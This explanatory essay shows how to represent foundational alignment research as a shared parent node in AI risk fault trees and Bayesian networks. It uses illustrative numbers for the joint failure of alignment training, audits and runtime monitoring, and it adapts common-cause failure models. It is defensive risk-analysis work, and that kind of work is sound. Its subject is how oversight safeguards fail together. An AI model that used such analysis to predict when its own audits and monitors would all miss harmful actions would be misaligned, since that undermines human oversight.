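# Foundational alignment research as a shared parent node in fault trees and Bayesian networks

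## Safeguards, risk trees and research that serves several safeguards

Quantitative risk models estimate how probable a harm is. Analysts split the path to the harm into smaller events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities by fixed rules. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power and aerospace in the mid-twentieth century, and several research groups are now adapting it to advanced AI. An AI risk model also includes safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as alignment training, a pre-deployment audit or runtime monitoring. Foundational research, meaning work on how AI models learn and compute, is harder to count in a risk model because it belongs to no single safeguard, but its results could make training, audits and monitoring all more reliable.

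An analyst could lower the failure probability of each of the three safeguards separately, as though each depended on a different, unrelated project. Alternatively, the analyst could add one event, "the research delivered", and make all three failure probabilities depend on it. Both methods can give each safeguard the same overall chance of failing, but they give different probabilities that the safeguards fail together. This difference matters where safeguards back one another up, because harm then gets through only if they all fail.

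### Fault trees and the running example

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the first large-scale use of fault trees to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at American nuclear plants. The foreword to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) credits the method with uncovering weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed.

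The analyst starts with the *top event*, the outcome to avoid, and works backwards through its causes to *basic events*, which the tree does not break down further. Each basic event has a probability.

Suppose a model is capable of serious harm and three safeguards are meant to prevent it. Alignment training fails if it leaves the model disposed to cause the harm. The audit fails if the auditors clear the model anyway. Monitoring fails if it misses the model's harmful action. In the fault tree, the harm is the top event and the three failures are the basic events.

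*Gates* join the events. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all the events below it happen. In the running example, harm occurs only if all three safeguards fail, so an AND gate sits directly under the top event. This is a redundant arrangement. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any event below it happens, which gives a series arrangement.

Now the numbers, which are illustrative and estimate nothing. Without the research result each safeguard fails with probability a = 0.4, and with it each fails with probability b = 0.2. The AND gate multiplies:

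- without the research, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064;
- with the research, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

Halving each failure probability divides the risk by eight. Both figures are conditional on a dangerous model existing, so the overall risk in each case is the figure multiplied by the probability that such a model exists. With an OR gate over the same three events, harm would be avoided only if all three safeguards held, and the risk without the research would be 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

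Cubing a probability to get the chance that all three safeguards fail assumes that learning about one failure would not change the estimate for the next. In general, the chance that all three fail is the chance that training fails, times the chance that the audit fails *given that training failed*, times the chance that monitoring fails *given that both failed*. The running example stipulates that the assumption holds once the state of the research is known. This leaves open whether it holds while the state of the research is unknown, and fault trees are not the most convenient notation for that question.

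### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of variables, drawn as nodes, and arrows between them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe such networks as a way to write down assumptions about conditional independence in a directed graph without loops. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first node is a *parent* of the second, and the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first.

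In the running example a node R stands for whether the research delivered usable understanding in time. R equals 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, and the delivery probability, r, is 0.5. R is a parent of all three safeguard nodes, which makes it the shared research node. Each safeguard node has a *conditional probability table*, which lists its failure probability for every state of its parents. With one parent that has two states, the table has two rows. Set side by side, the three tables look like this, with the resulting risk in the last column:

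| Did the research deliver? | Training fails | Audit fails | Monitoring fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (R = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| Yes (R = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

Two events are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if, once we know that variable's value, learning whether one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The three failures are conditionally independent given R, so we can multiply their probabilities within each row of the table.

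When R is unknown, the audit and monitoring failures are no longer independent. Before the audit result is known, monitoring fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Audits fail more often without the research result, so learning that the audit failed raises the probability that the result is absent from one half to 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. The probability that monitoring fails then rises to ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.2, or one third. This happens because the audit's failure is evidence about a shared cause, not because it affects the monitor. The shift from 0.30 to 0.33 is small, but a model with three separate improvements does not include it.

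### What sets foundational research apart

Foundational research can prevent harm only through safeguards. A complete and correct theory of how neural networks form goals would not stop a single harmful action if nobody used it to train, audit or monitor models. The network therefore has arrows from R to the safeguards but none from R to the harm. Without the three safeguard nodes, the value of R would not affect the probability of harm.

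The research is therefore worth no more than the improvement it makes to the safeguards. If a safeguard would fail just as often with the result as without it, so that b equals a, the research contributes nothing through that safeguard, however deep the science. The same is true if developers never build the result into the safeguard. The running example sets uptake aside for now and assumes that a delivered result reaches all three safeguards.

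A single project can produce both foundational research and a safeguard. In interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, finding out how a network represents deception would be foundational research. A detector that reads those representations while the model runs and alerts a human operator would be a safeguard. The risk model should have a separate node for each, because the finding could also help auditors, while the detector has only one use.

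The way developers make AI systems gives a reason to expect such shared benefits. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that the internal structure of these systems comes from fitting free variables to data, so developers have no first-principles blueprint of what they have built. The lack of a blueprint plausibly hinders everyone who trains, audits or monitors a model. Touzet and colleagues also describe the results of interpretability in closing this gap as limited so far. This argument makes arrows from R to several safeguards plausible, but it does not determine how likely R = 1 is or how much lower b is than a.

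### How current AI risk models treat dependence

Jackson and colleagues write in the workshop paper that most current models "simply assume parameter independence", and that this assumption is rarely justified. Parameters are the numbers that go into a model, such as the success probability of one step in an attack. If they are independent, an error in one gives no information about errors in the others. As a counterexample, the paper describes a language model that is good at writing malware. It is probably also good at helping malware escape detection, so the two step probabilities should rise together. The defenders' three failure probabilities in the running example also vary together, since they are either all 0.4 or all 0.2.

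The workshop's verdict rests on an argument about capabilities, not on a tally of models. But several of its authors also wrote the risk models under discussion, so they are partly judging their own work, which speaks for the verdict's candour. Touzet and colleagues had already observed that published work on risk quantification tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities. The two papers share authors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be between independent groups.

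The workshop paper compares two proposals for building AI risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of them, the scenario-based approach, in six steps. Analysts pick representative scenarios and break each one into a sequence of events. They calculate risk by multiplying how often something sets off the sequence, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the size of the harm. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI assistance. Experts then judge how the numbers would change for an AI system with a given benchmark score, and a simulation draws many samples from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also criticise attempts to quantify safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for "problematic assumptions of independence"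 among the arguments.

The other proposal is in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, where Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from the governance question of when an AI-enabled cyber threat becomes intolerable. They propose answering it with a Bayesian network and use phishing as an example, turning qualitative findings about how AI changes such attacks into variables. This approach emphasises the causes that jointly push risk over a threshold and gives less operational detail about single attacks. Defensive measures can also be nodes in the network, so something like R would fit naturally. The workshop paper lists drawbacks, including that a standard network has no feedback loops and that the probability tables grow as the network becomes more complex. It separately argues for keeping parameters few in any kind of risk model, because the number of possible pairwise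 correlations grows with the square of the number of parameters and modelling those dependencies well is demanding.

The two approaches differ less than their names suggest, because the cyber application of the scenario-based method is itself a set of nine Bayesian networks. Each network has a benchmark score at its root, and the success probabilities of the attack steps that AI could affect depend on that score. The score is the closest counterpart to the shared research node, but on the attackers' side. Murray and colleagues note that conditioning on it helps capture the correlation between steps. To handle expert disagreement, they take all the numbers in each simulation run from a single expert, so an expert's consistent pessimism carries through the whole run. They warn, however, that their networks cannot answer some questions, such as how likely one attack step is to succeed given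 that another did. In the running example, a conditional probability of this kind was one third.

Research on defences has so far dealt with shared failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, because layered protection is less effective the more weaknesses the layers share. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for guardrails around generative AI, goes further by modelling a shared cause mathematically, as one event that degrades all the layers at once. It treats the layers' misses as independent only if that event does not occur. It calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", since layers may share training data, base models or infrastructure.

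Coarser models cannot represent whether research serves one safeguard or several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) combines evaluation, containment, monitoring and intervention into a single variable for the weakness of safeguards. This is reasonable in a schematic model, but research could enter such a model only as a reduction in that variable. A discovery that greatly improves only audits would look the same as one that slightly improves every safeguard.

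*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets aside fault trees and event trees on methodological grounds. It favours systems-theoretic methods, which map who or what controls a system and identify how unsafe control actions could arise. Jackson and colleagues share part of this doubt, because classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the failure modes in advance, an assumption that fails for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They also report no consensus on which formalism suits which AI risk.

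That is a serious objection to reading 0.064 as a forecast. It matters less for the running example, which only compares two ways of counting the same research. The workshop paper makes a similar distinction between uses of risk models. Setting a safety threshold may call for conservative, upper-bound figures, whereas directional estimates may be enough for ranking mitigations.

The shared research node has no settled name. Reliability engineers speak of common-cause failure, which the IAEA defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. "Common-cause success" describes the opposite case, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards more likely to succeed, but it does not appear to be an established term in the field. No published AI risk model appears to contain a node for whether foundational research succeeded, though the modelling technique is old. In lecture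 slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes explicit methods, in which the analyst writes a specific root cause into the logic of the tree, from implicit methods, in which a parameter represents causes that nobody can identify. Drawing R as a node is an explicit method, and the analyst must therefore specify which safeguards the research would affect.

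## Building the shared research node in a fault tree and a Bayesian network

The five nodes of the Bayesian network for the running example are R, the three safeguards, and H, which represents harm. An arrow runs from each safeguard to H. The analyst then fills in a table for every node.

R has no parents, so its table holds a single number, r = 0.5. Each safeguard keeps its two-row table, with values 0.4 and 0.2. H has three parents with two states each, so its table has eight rows. Because the safeguards are redundant, the table encodes an AND gate, with the probability of harm equal to 1 in the row where all three safeguards fail and 0 in the other seven.

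The analyst multiplies one entry from each table to get the probability of any combination of states. The probability that the research succeeds, all three safeguards fail anyway and harm follows is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.004. Without the research result, the probability of the same three failures and harm is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.032. Harm occurs only if all three safeguards fail, so the risk, given that a dangerous model exists, is 0.004 + 0.032 = 0.036.

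The safeguards need not have equal numbers. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for the failure probabilities of safeguard i, the formula is

risk = r × b₁b₂b₃ + (1 − r) × a₁a₂a₃.

The weight r multiplies the product of the b's, because the b's apply when the research has delivered. It is easy to swap r and 1 − r by mistake, and doing so would not change the result in the running example, where both are 0.5.

A published satellite model shows how much swapping a shared node's two probabilities can matter. Zheng, Yao and Chen (2022), in *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems*, analyse the mechanism that tilts a satellite's antenna. Its drive shaft and harmonic reducer (a kind of gear) share a common-cause factor, which occurs with probability 0.108. The factor raises the shaft's failure probability from 0.019 to 0.187 and the reducer's from 0.013 to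 0.143. It is harmful, so it corresponds to the research being absent. The probability that both parts fail should be 0.108 × 0.187 × 0.143 + 0.892 × 0.019 × 0.013, or about 0.0031. The paper's table of joint probabilities gives 0.0239, nearly eight times as much, which is the result if the factor occurs with probability 0.892 instead. Zheng and colleagues checked their algorithm against a separate software package and got matching results, but such a check cannot catch swapped probabilities if both calculations used them.

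### The missing result as a basic event

A fault tree is built from things that go wrong, so the analyst replaces "the research delivered" with its opposite, event M, "research result missing", which has probability 1 − r = 0.5.

M alone does not make a safeguard fail. Without the result each safeguard still holds six times out of ten. The tree needs something between M and the failure, and it can get this by giving safeguard i two routes to failure:

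- its own fault, Iᵢ, occurs, with probability b = 0.2, whatever the state of the research;
- M occurs together with a dependent fault, Cᵢ, which the research result would have prevented.

An AND gate joins M and Cᵢ, and an OR gate joins the two routes. It remains to find the probability of Cᵢ, here called c. If M has occurred, the safeguard holds only if neither Iᵢ nor Cᵢ occurs, and this must happen with probability 1 − a. So (1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − a, which gives

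c = (a − b) / (1 − b) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

In 100 cases, the safeguard would hold in 80 with the result and in 60 without it. The missing result therefore makes the safeguard fail in 20 of the 80 cases where it would otherwise hold, so c = 20/80 = 0.25. Using the difference a − b = 0.2 for c would give a failure probability without the research of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 instead of the correct 0.4, because some of the dependent faults would occur in cases where the safeguard had already failed on its own.

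This tree cannot represent a research result that makes a safeguard worse, because b would then exceed a and the formula would give a negative c. The network can represent one, since the analyst enters the two numbers directly.

Engineers have long used this device. NASA's handbook includes a variant of the INHIBIT gate for a condition that is necessary for a fault but not always sufficient; a second input gives the share of cases in which the fault follows. For the dependent route, M is that condition and c is that share. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a safety-analysis tool that lets users define common causes as explicit events that may trigger a set of dependent faults, and treats all other faults as independent. Its example is debris from a burst engine, which can disable several parts of an aircraft at once.

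C₁, C₂ and C₃ are separate events, and they may be quite different kinds of fault even when they share a cause. Without a good theory of how networks form goals, developers might train on the wrong examples and the monitoring team might watch the wrong signals. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010) make the same point about emergency diesel generators in nuclear plants in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*. Poor maintenance can break a valve part in one generator and disable the other through an unrelated mechanism.

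### Eight cut sets and an overcount

A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. Harm occurs only if all three safeguards fail, and each can fail by either of two routes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets.

| How the safeguards fail | Minimal cut sets | Probability of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All through their own faults | {I₁, I₂, I₃} | 0.008 | 0.008 |
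| Two through their own faults, one through the missing result | {I₁, I₂, M, C₃}, {I₁, I₃, M, C₂}, {I₂, I₃, M, C₁} | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| One through its own fault, two through the missing result | {I₁, M, C₂, C₃}, {I₂, M, C₁, C₃}, {I₃, M, C₁, C₂} | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| All through the missing result | {M, C₁, C₂, C₃} | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

M appears at most once in each set, however many safeguards depend on it. If the analyst gave each safeguard its own copy of M, the tree would describe three unrelated projects, and the calculated risk would be 0.3³, or 0.027.

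The sums in the last column total 0.0496, not 0.036. Adding the cut sets' probabilities is the *rare-event approximation*, which much fault-tree software uses by default. It overcounts because several cut sets can occur at once. For instance, if all seven basic events happen, harm occurs once, but the sum includes that case eight times.

The excess in this tree comes from double-counting cases where both of a safeguard's faults occur. When M has occurred, adding the cut sets amounts to adding the probabilities of each safeguard's two routes to failure, which gives 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The correct figure is 0.40, since both faults occur together with probability 0.05. Cubing these figures gives 0.091 instead of 0.064, which makes the total 38 per cent too high.

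NASA describes the approximation as typically accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, but every basic event here is above that. The handbook also recommends a more accurate method if the cut-set probabilities add up to more than 0.1. Here they add up to only 0.05, so this second test would not have revealed the problem. For AI safeguards, the first test is the one to apply. If a and b were ten times smaller, at 0.04 and 0.02, the error would be under 3 per cent, even with M at 0.5.

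Two standard refinements are of limited help. The analyst can subtract the probability that each pair of cut sets occurs together, which in this example gives a lower bound of 0.031, so the true value lies between 0.031 and 0.050. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, give an upper-bound formula that treats the cut sets as if they were independent, which yields 0.0485. They point out that cut sets normally are not independent, since one basic event may belong to several of them. In the running example, M belongs to seven of the eight cut sets.

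The exact probability of harm is easy to calculate by treating the cases with and without M separately. If M does not occur, only the cut set {I₁, I₂, I₃} can cause harm, with probability 0.008. If M occurs, each safeguard fails with probability 0.4, so all three fail with probability 0.064. Weighting each case by one half gives 0.036, the same result as the Bayesian network. A *binary decision diagram* does this mechanically for any fault tree. It branches on one basic event at a time, so the paths ending in failure never overlap and their probabilities can be added. With M at the top, the diagram for this tree has nine such paths, one without M and eight with it.

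### Two other ways to draw the node

Analysts who prefer not to invent the dependent faults C₁ to C₃ can use a *house event*, the fault tree symbol for something that is normally expected to happen and is not itself a fault. They treat "research delivered" as a house event and evaluate the tree twice, with failure probabilities of 0.2 when the event is on and 0.4 when it is off. They then weight the results, 0.008 and 0.064, by r and 1 − r respectively.

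This method is quick and uses a and b unchanged. It also works for research that makes a safeguard worse. But the averaging happens outside the tree, so the missing result never appears in a cut set, and the cut sets don't show that it takes part in seven of the eight combinations. Each additional shared cause also doubles the number of runs.

With a NOT gate, the analyst can model the cases with and without R in one tree. The gate's output occurs exactly when its input does not. The analyst enters R as an event and gives each safeguard two faults, Aᵢ with probability 0.4 and Bᵢ with probability 0.2. The safeguard fails if R and Bᵢ both occur, or if Aᵢ occurs without R. The risk is again 0.036.

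The problem arises when Bᵢ occurs and Aᵢ does not, because the safeguard then holds without the research and fails with it. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are independent, this has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for each safeguard. The analyst only wanted to express that the research halves the failure probability, but the model also implies that the research would break a working safeguard in 12 per cent of cases.

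Engineers call such a tree *non-coherent*. *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis* (Andrews, 2001) defines a non-coherent tree as one in which a working component can contribute to system failure. Minimal cut sets are then not enough, because the combinations that lead to failure may include things that went right. Andrews finds that this can make failure combinations harder to list and the calculation harder to do, although binary decision diagrams overcome some of the difficulties.

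A NOT gate causes this problem only when R appears in the tree both with and without the negation. If R appears only under NOT gates, "not R" is the same event as M. The tree built on M avoids the problem, because any safeguard that holds without the result also holds with it. Both trees give the same probability for everything an observer could record. They differ on what would have happened to a particular safeguard had the research turned out otherwise. For research that only helps, the tree with M gives the more sensible answer.

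### From any fault tree to a network

The agreement between tree and network is no accident of the example. Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed that any fault tree can be turned directly into a Bayesian network. The procedure, which Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, spell out, is short:

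1. Each basic event becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability. If an event appears in several places in the tree, it still becomes only one node.
2. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs.
3. The table of an AND gate has probability 1 in the row where all inputs occur and 0 elsewhere. The table of an OR gate has 1 in every row where at least one input occurs.

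The procedure gives 14 nodes for the running example, seven for the basic events and seven for the gates. M appears under all three safeguards in the tree, so it becomes one node with three outgoing arrows, which is the shared research node with its states reversed. The analyst can then average over the faults I and C, which leaves the two-row tables with 0.4 and 0.2 and reduces the network to its original five nodes.

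Converting a network to a fault tree takes more ingenuity because a fault tree's gates have fixed outcomes. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) explains that a network can use conditional probabilities in place of these gates. No gate corresponds to a table entry of 0.4, so the dependent faults C₁ to C₃ are included only to represent that number in the tree.

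Portinale and Bobbio describe several things that become easier in the network, and three of them matter for the research node. The first is representing uncertain gates. In their example, a control system loses both of its power supplies, but a spare that it shares with other systems is free 30 per cent of the time, so the system fails with probability 0.7 instead of 1. Similarly, if people sometimes stopped the harm after all three safeguards had failed, the last row of node H's table would be below 1, and the risk would shrink in proportion.

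Nodes in a Bayesian network can also have more than two states. The research might well produce only part of an answer, which a yes-or-no node can't represent. R can instead have a third state, "partly delivered", which adds a third row to each safeguard's table. A fault tree would need separate events for a partial result and no result, plus a gate to stop both from occurring at once.

The last of the three is dependent failure, which a fault tree can model at least when the cause has two states, as the tree with M and C₁ to C₃ shows. Portinale and Bobbio therefore overstate the limits of fault trees when they describe a power supply whose over-voltage can damage a processor and write that a fault tree cannot model this kind of information. The network does, however, need only one arrow where the tree needs an extra event and an extra gate.

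Bayesian networks have drawbacks too. Portinale and Bobbio note that minimal cut sets, which engineers find useful, no longer make sense once the tables contain probabilities other than 0 and 1. The tables also grow quickly with the number of parents. Kelly and colleagues give each generator nine possible causes of failure, so a complete table would have 2⁹, or 512, rows. They instead use a *noisy-OR* table, in which each cause acts independently and needs only one number, plus a background probability for causes outside the model. The tree above has the same form, with b as the background probability and c as the strength of M. If the safeguards depended on several lines of foundational research, this form would add one number per safeguard for each new line instead of doubling the table.

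### Learning from failures

Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to infer the likely causes of observed failures. In the running example, observing one failure raises the probability that the next safeguard fails from 0.30 to about 0.33, and observing a second raises it further.

| Safeguards seen to fail | Probability that the result is missing | Probability that the next safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
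| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Three | 0.89 | – |

The middle column comes from Bayes' rule. Two failures have probability 0.4² = 0.16 without the result and 0.2² = 0.04 with it. Both states were equally likely at first, so after two failures the result is missing with probability 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. The next safeguard then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Multiplying the entries in the last column, 0.30 × 0.333 × 0.36, gives 0.036, the same risk as before. If the audit holds instead, the probability that monitoring fails drops from 0.30 to 0.286.

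The last column can never exceed 0.4, the failure probability without the research, however many failures are observed. The updates are small because the research makes only a moderate difference and its absence was quite likely from the start. The satellite mechanism's shared factor is rare but has a strong effect, so the update is larger. With the stated inputs, the reducer's failure probability roughly triples, from 0.027 to 0.084, once the shaft has failed.

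Nuclear regulators face this problem when one of two redundant generators fails and they must judge how serious the incident is. Kelly and colleagues, from Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warn that leaving the shared-failure probabilities at their usual values may significantly underestimate the risk. They object that the usual parametric models count joint failures without separating the causes. In the network they propose, the second generator's failure probability depends on what investigators find about the cause. With their numbers, which they stress are only illustrative, a generator normally fails with probability 0.0051. If its twin has failed, the probability is 0.0095 when there was a design error and 0.0049 when none of the listed causes was present.

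As in that last case, a failed audit in the running example provides no further information about monitoring once it is clear that the research has succeeded. The probability that monitoring fails stays at 0.2. An AI developer that discovers a failed audit should therefore ask why it failed before revising its confidence in everything else.

Observing the top event can also change which component looks weakest. Portinale and Bobbio apply their method to an industrial controller with three parallel channels. Before any failure is observed, its digital output units look slightly more reliable than its digital input units, with failure probabilities of 0.093 and 0.106. Given that the whole controller has failed, the order reverses, with probabilities of 0.204 for the outputs and 0.172 for the inputs, because the input side has more redundancy and is less often the cause. The last row of the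 table gives the same calculation for the running example. If the harm has occurred, the research result was missing with probability 0.89.

### Observing the research and paying for it

Everything in the table is based on observation, but predicting the effects of a deliberate change requires a different calculation. Jackson and colleagues point to the *do-calculus*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for this purpose. For a simple network, the main rule is that setting a node to some value by intervention also removes the arrows that lead into that node.

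Suppose the developer cancels the audit to save time, so that in the network it fails with probability 1. Monitoring still fails with probability 0.30, because a cancelled audit is no evidence about the state of the research. The risk is now the probability that the remaining two safeguards both fail, which is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.10. If the audit had gone ahead and failed, the risk would have been 0.333 × 0.36 = 0.12. The risks differ because only the genuine failure makes it more likely that the research result is missing.

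R has no parents in the basic network, so the risk is 0.008 whether we observe that the research delivered or make it deliver. This equality can fail if R and the safeguards share a cause. For example, competent developers may be both more likely to produce good research and more careful with their audits. Competence then needs its own node, with arrows to R and to the safeguards. If we compared developers with and without the research result, we would attribute some of the benefit of competence to the research, and the difference between a and b would look larger than it is.

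Nobody can set R directly in any case. A funder can only change the odds, and the network can represent this with a funding node as a parent of R. Let the research deliver with probability 0.3 without the extra money and 0.5 with it. The risk formula can be rearranged as

risk = 0.064 − r × (0.064 − 0.008) = 0.064 − 0.056r,

so the risk is 0.0472 without the money and 0.036 with it. The funding cuts the risk by 0.2 × 0.056 = 0.0112. Because the risk falls in a straight line as r rises, a further increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would be worth exactly as much.

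The calculation assumes that the money affects the safeguards only through R. If the funder took it from the audit budget, the network would also need an arrow from funding to the audit, and the audit's failure probabilities would go up. The calculation also assumes that the funding causes the increase from 0.3 to 0.5. Funders try to pick strong teams, some of which would have delivered without the grant, so the success rates of funded and unfunded projects could differ by 0.2 even if the money made no difference.

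## Common-cause failure models turned into models of shared success

The shared research node gives several safeguards a common cause. Reliability engineers have had quantitative models of common causes since the 1980s, but they built them for causes of failure. O'Connor and Mosleh's *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent Failures* illustrates the problem with Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, whose three engines all lost oil because mechanics had left out the O-ring seals. An analyst who multiplied the three engines' failure probabilities would have missed the maintenance work common to all three. The same dependence can also help. A checklist that led the mechanics to fit the seals would have protected every engine.

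An analyst can reverse each standard common-cause failure model so that the shared cause makes safeguards hold rather than fail. This works poorly for models in which the shared cause determines the outcome, because a research result only changes the probability that safeguards hold.

### The beta factor

In the beta-factor model every component has the same total failure probability Q. The analyst attributes a share β of it to a cause that fails all the components together, and the remaining (1 − β)Q to faults peculiar to one component. Three redundant components all fail if the shared cause occurs or if each has a fault of its own:

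risk ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 to the probability that all three components fail, and separate faults contribute less than a millionth. If the components were independent, the probability would be 0.01³, or 0.000001. A shared cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes the risk about a thousand times higher, and adding a fourth component would barely reduce that risk.

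The model needs only one number beyond Q, which helps explain its popularity. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes the model as the normal approach for Britain's Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors, although by then there was some pressure to consider a more detailed method.

### One event that makes every safeguard hold

In the mirror image, each safeguard holds with probability p, and a share β of p comes from an event S that makes all the safeguards hold. S therefore has probability βp. The probability that three safeguards all fail follows in three steps:

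1. A safeguard fails only if S does not occur and the safeguard also fails on its own. Let f be the probability that it fails on its own when S has not occurred. Then 1 − p = (1 − βp) × f, so f = (1 − p) / (1 − βp).
2. All three fail only if S does not occur and each fails on its own, which has probability (1 − βp) × f³.
3. Putting in the value of f gives (1 − p)³ / (1 − βp)².

In the running example each safeguard fails with probability 0.3 while the state of the research is unknown, so p = 0.7. With β = 0.5, S has probability 0.35 and f is 0.3/0.65, or 0.46. All three safeguards then fail with probability 0.064, against 0.3³ = 0.027 if they were independent. (The running example's risk without the research is also 0.064, but that is a coincidence.)

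A shared cause behind half of all successes multiplies the risk by 2.4, whereas a shared cause behind a tenth of all failures multiplied it by a thousand. The difference arises because the shared event in the failure model is enough to cause harm on its own, while in the success model the three safeguards may each still hold without the shared cause. Even if the shared cause were behind every success (β = 1), the risk would be 0.3, eleven times the independent figure.

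The usual way of splitting the probability also stops working. Engineers find the separate part of Q by subtracting the shared part, which works well when the numbers are small. For example, a shared cause at 0.001 and a separate fault at 0.009 combine to 0.009991, almost exactly 0.01. With p = 0.7 and β = 0.5, subtraction would give S and the safeguard's own success a probability of 0.35 each. If the two were treated as independent, they would coincide in 12 per cent of cases. The safeguard would then hold with probability 1 − 0.65² = 0.58 instead of 0.70, and the joint failure probability would be 0.65⁴ = 0.18, nearly three times too high. The formula above avoids this error because f applies only to cases where S has not occurred.

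No single value of β reproduces the running example. In that example, two safeguards fail together with probability 0.10. The mirrored formula for a pair, (1 − p)² / (1 − βp), equals 0.10 when β is about 0.14. Three safeguards fail together with probability 0.036, which requires a β of about 0.19.

The reason becomes clear when failures occur one after another. In the table, the beta-factor model and its mirror each use the β that gives the right answer for pairs.

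| Model | Next safeguard fails, after one failure | Next safeguard fails, after two failures | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared event makes all hold (β = 0.14) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Running example | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Shared event makes all fail (β = 0.07) | 0.333 | 0.43 | 0.043 |

If S makes every safeguard hold, one failure proves that S did not occur, and further failures add no evidence about S. In the running example, no number of failures proves that the research result is missing, so each failure is still informative. With a shared cause of failure, two failures in a row make it considerably more likely that the cause is present and will make the third safeguard fail too.

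These errors are tolerable for three safeguards, given how rough the inputs would be, but they grow with the number of safeguards. With five, the running example's risk would be 0.0053, while the mirrored beta factor would give 0.0037 and the ordinary one 0.022. The ordinary model's figure is so high because adding safeguards cannot push its risk below the probability of the shared cause.

### Alpha factors and a count of advances

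A cause may affect two components and spare a third, which the beta factor cannot represent. Alpha factors can. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, define αₖ as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of a group's m components fail. If nₖ is the number of such events, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

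To calculate a risk, the analyst also needs Qₖ, the probability that one *particular* set of k components fails together. The formula comes from NUREG/CR-5485, guidelines that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998. For components that operators test at the same time, it is

Qₖ = (k / G) × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ.

Qₜ is the total failure probability of one component. G is the number of sets of k components that include a given component; for m = 3, G is 1, 2 and 1 when k is 1, 2 and 3. The remaining term, αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, is the average number of components that fail in an event. If operators stagger the tests, the formula simplifies to Qₖ = αₖQₜ / G.

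In a model of shared success, an alpha factor is the share of research advances that improve exactly one, two or three safeguards. Suppose, using invented counts, that 12 of 20 advances improved one safeguard, five improved two and three improved all three.

| Safeguards improved | Advances | Alpha factor | Share of one safeguard's improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Two | 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
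| Three | 3 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The last column comes from the formula for simultaneous tests, and counting confirms it. The advances produced 12 + 10 + 9 = 31 improvements, nine of which came from the three most general advances. So the 15 per cent of advances that help every safeguard account for 29 per cent of the improvements to any one safeguard.

An analyst who picked one safeguard, listed what had improved it and then checked the other two would get the last column directly. The shorter formula, for staggered tests, suits counts made this way. Using that formula with the shares of advances would understate the contribution of general results by half.

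Collecting real counts would be difficult. Researchers would have to list advances without knowing which had proved useful, then measure the failure probability of all three safeguards before and after each one, even where nobody expected an effect. They would need a rule for what counts as one advance, because a general theory published as three applied papers could be recorded as three advances that each helped one safeguard instead of one that helped all three. They would also need a time limit for counting successes as joint. Engineers count failures as joint if they fall within the period for which the system has to work, but a finding might reach training this year and audits in five years. Nobody appears to have kept such a record for AI safeguards.

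Even with a good record, alpha factors would not give the delivery probability r, which has to come from elsewhere. They describe only events in which something happened, so they leave out advances that improved nothing.

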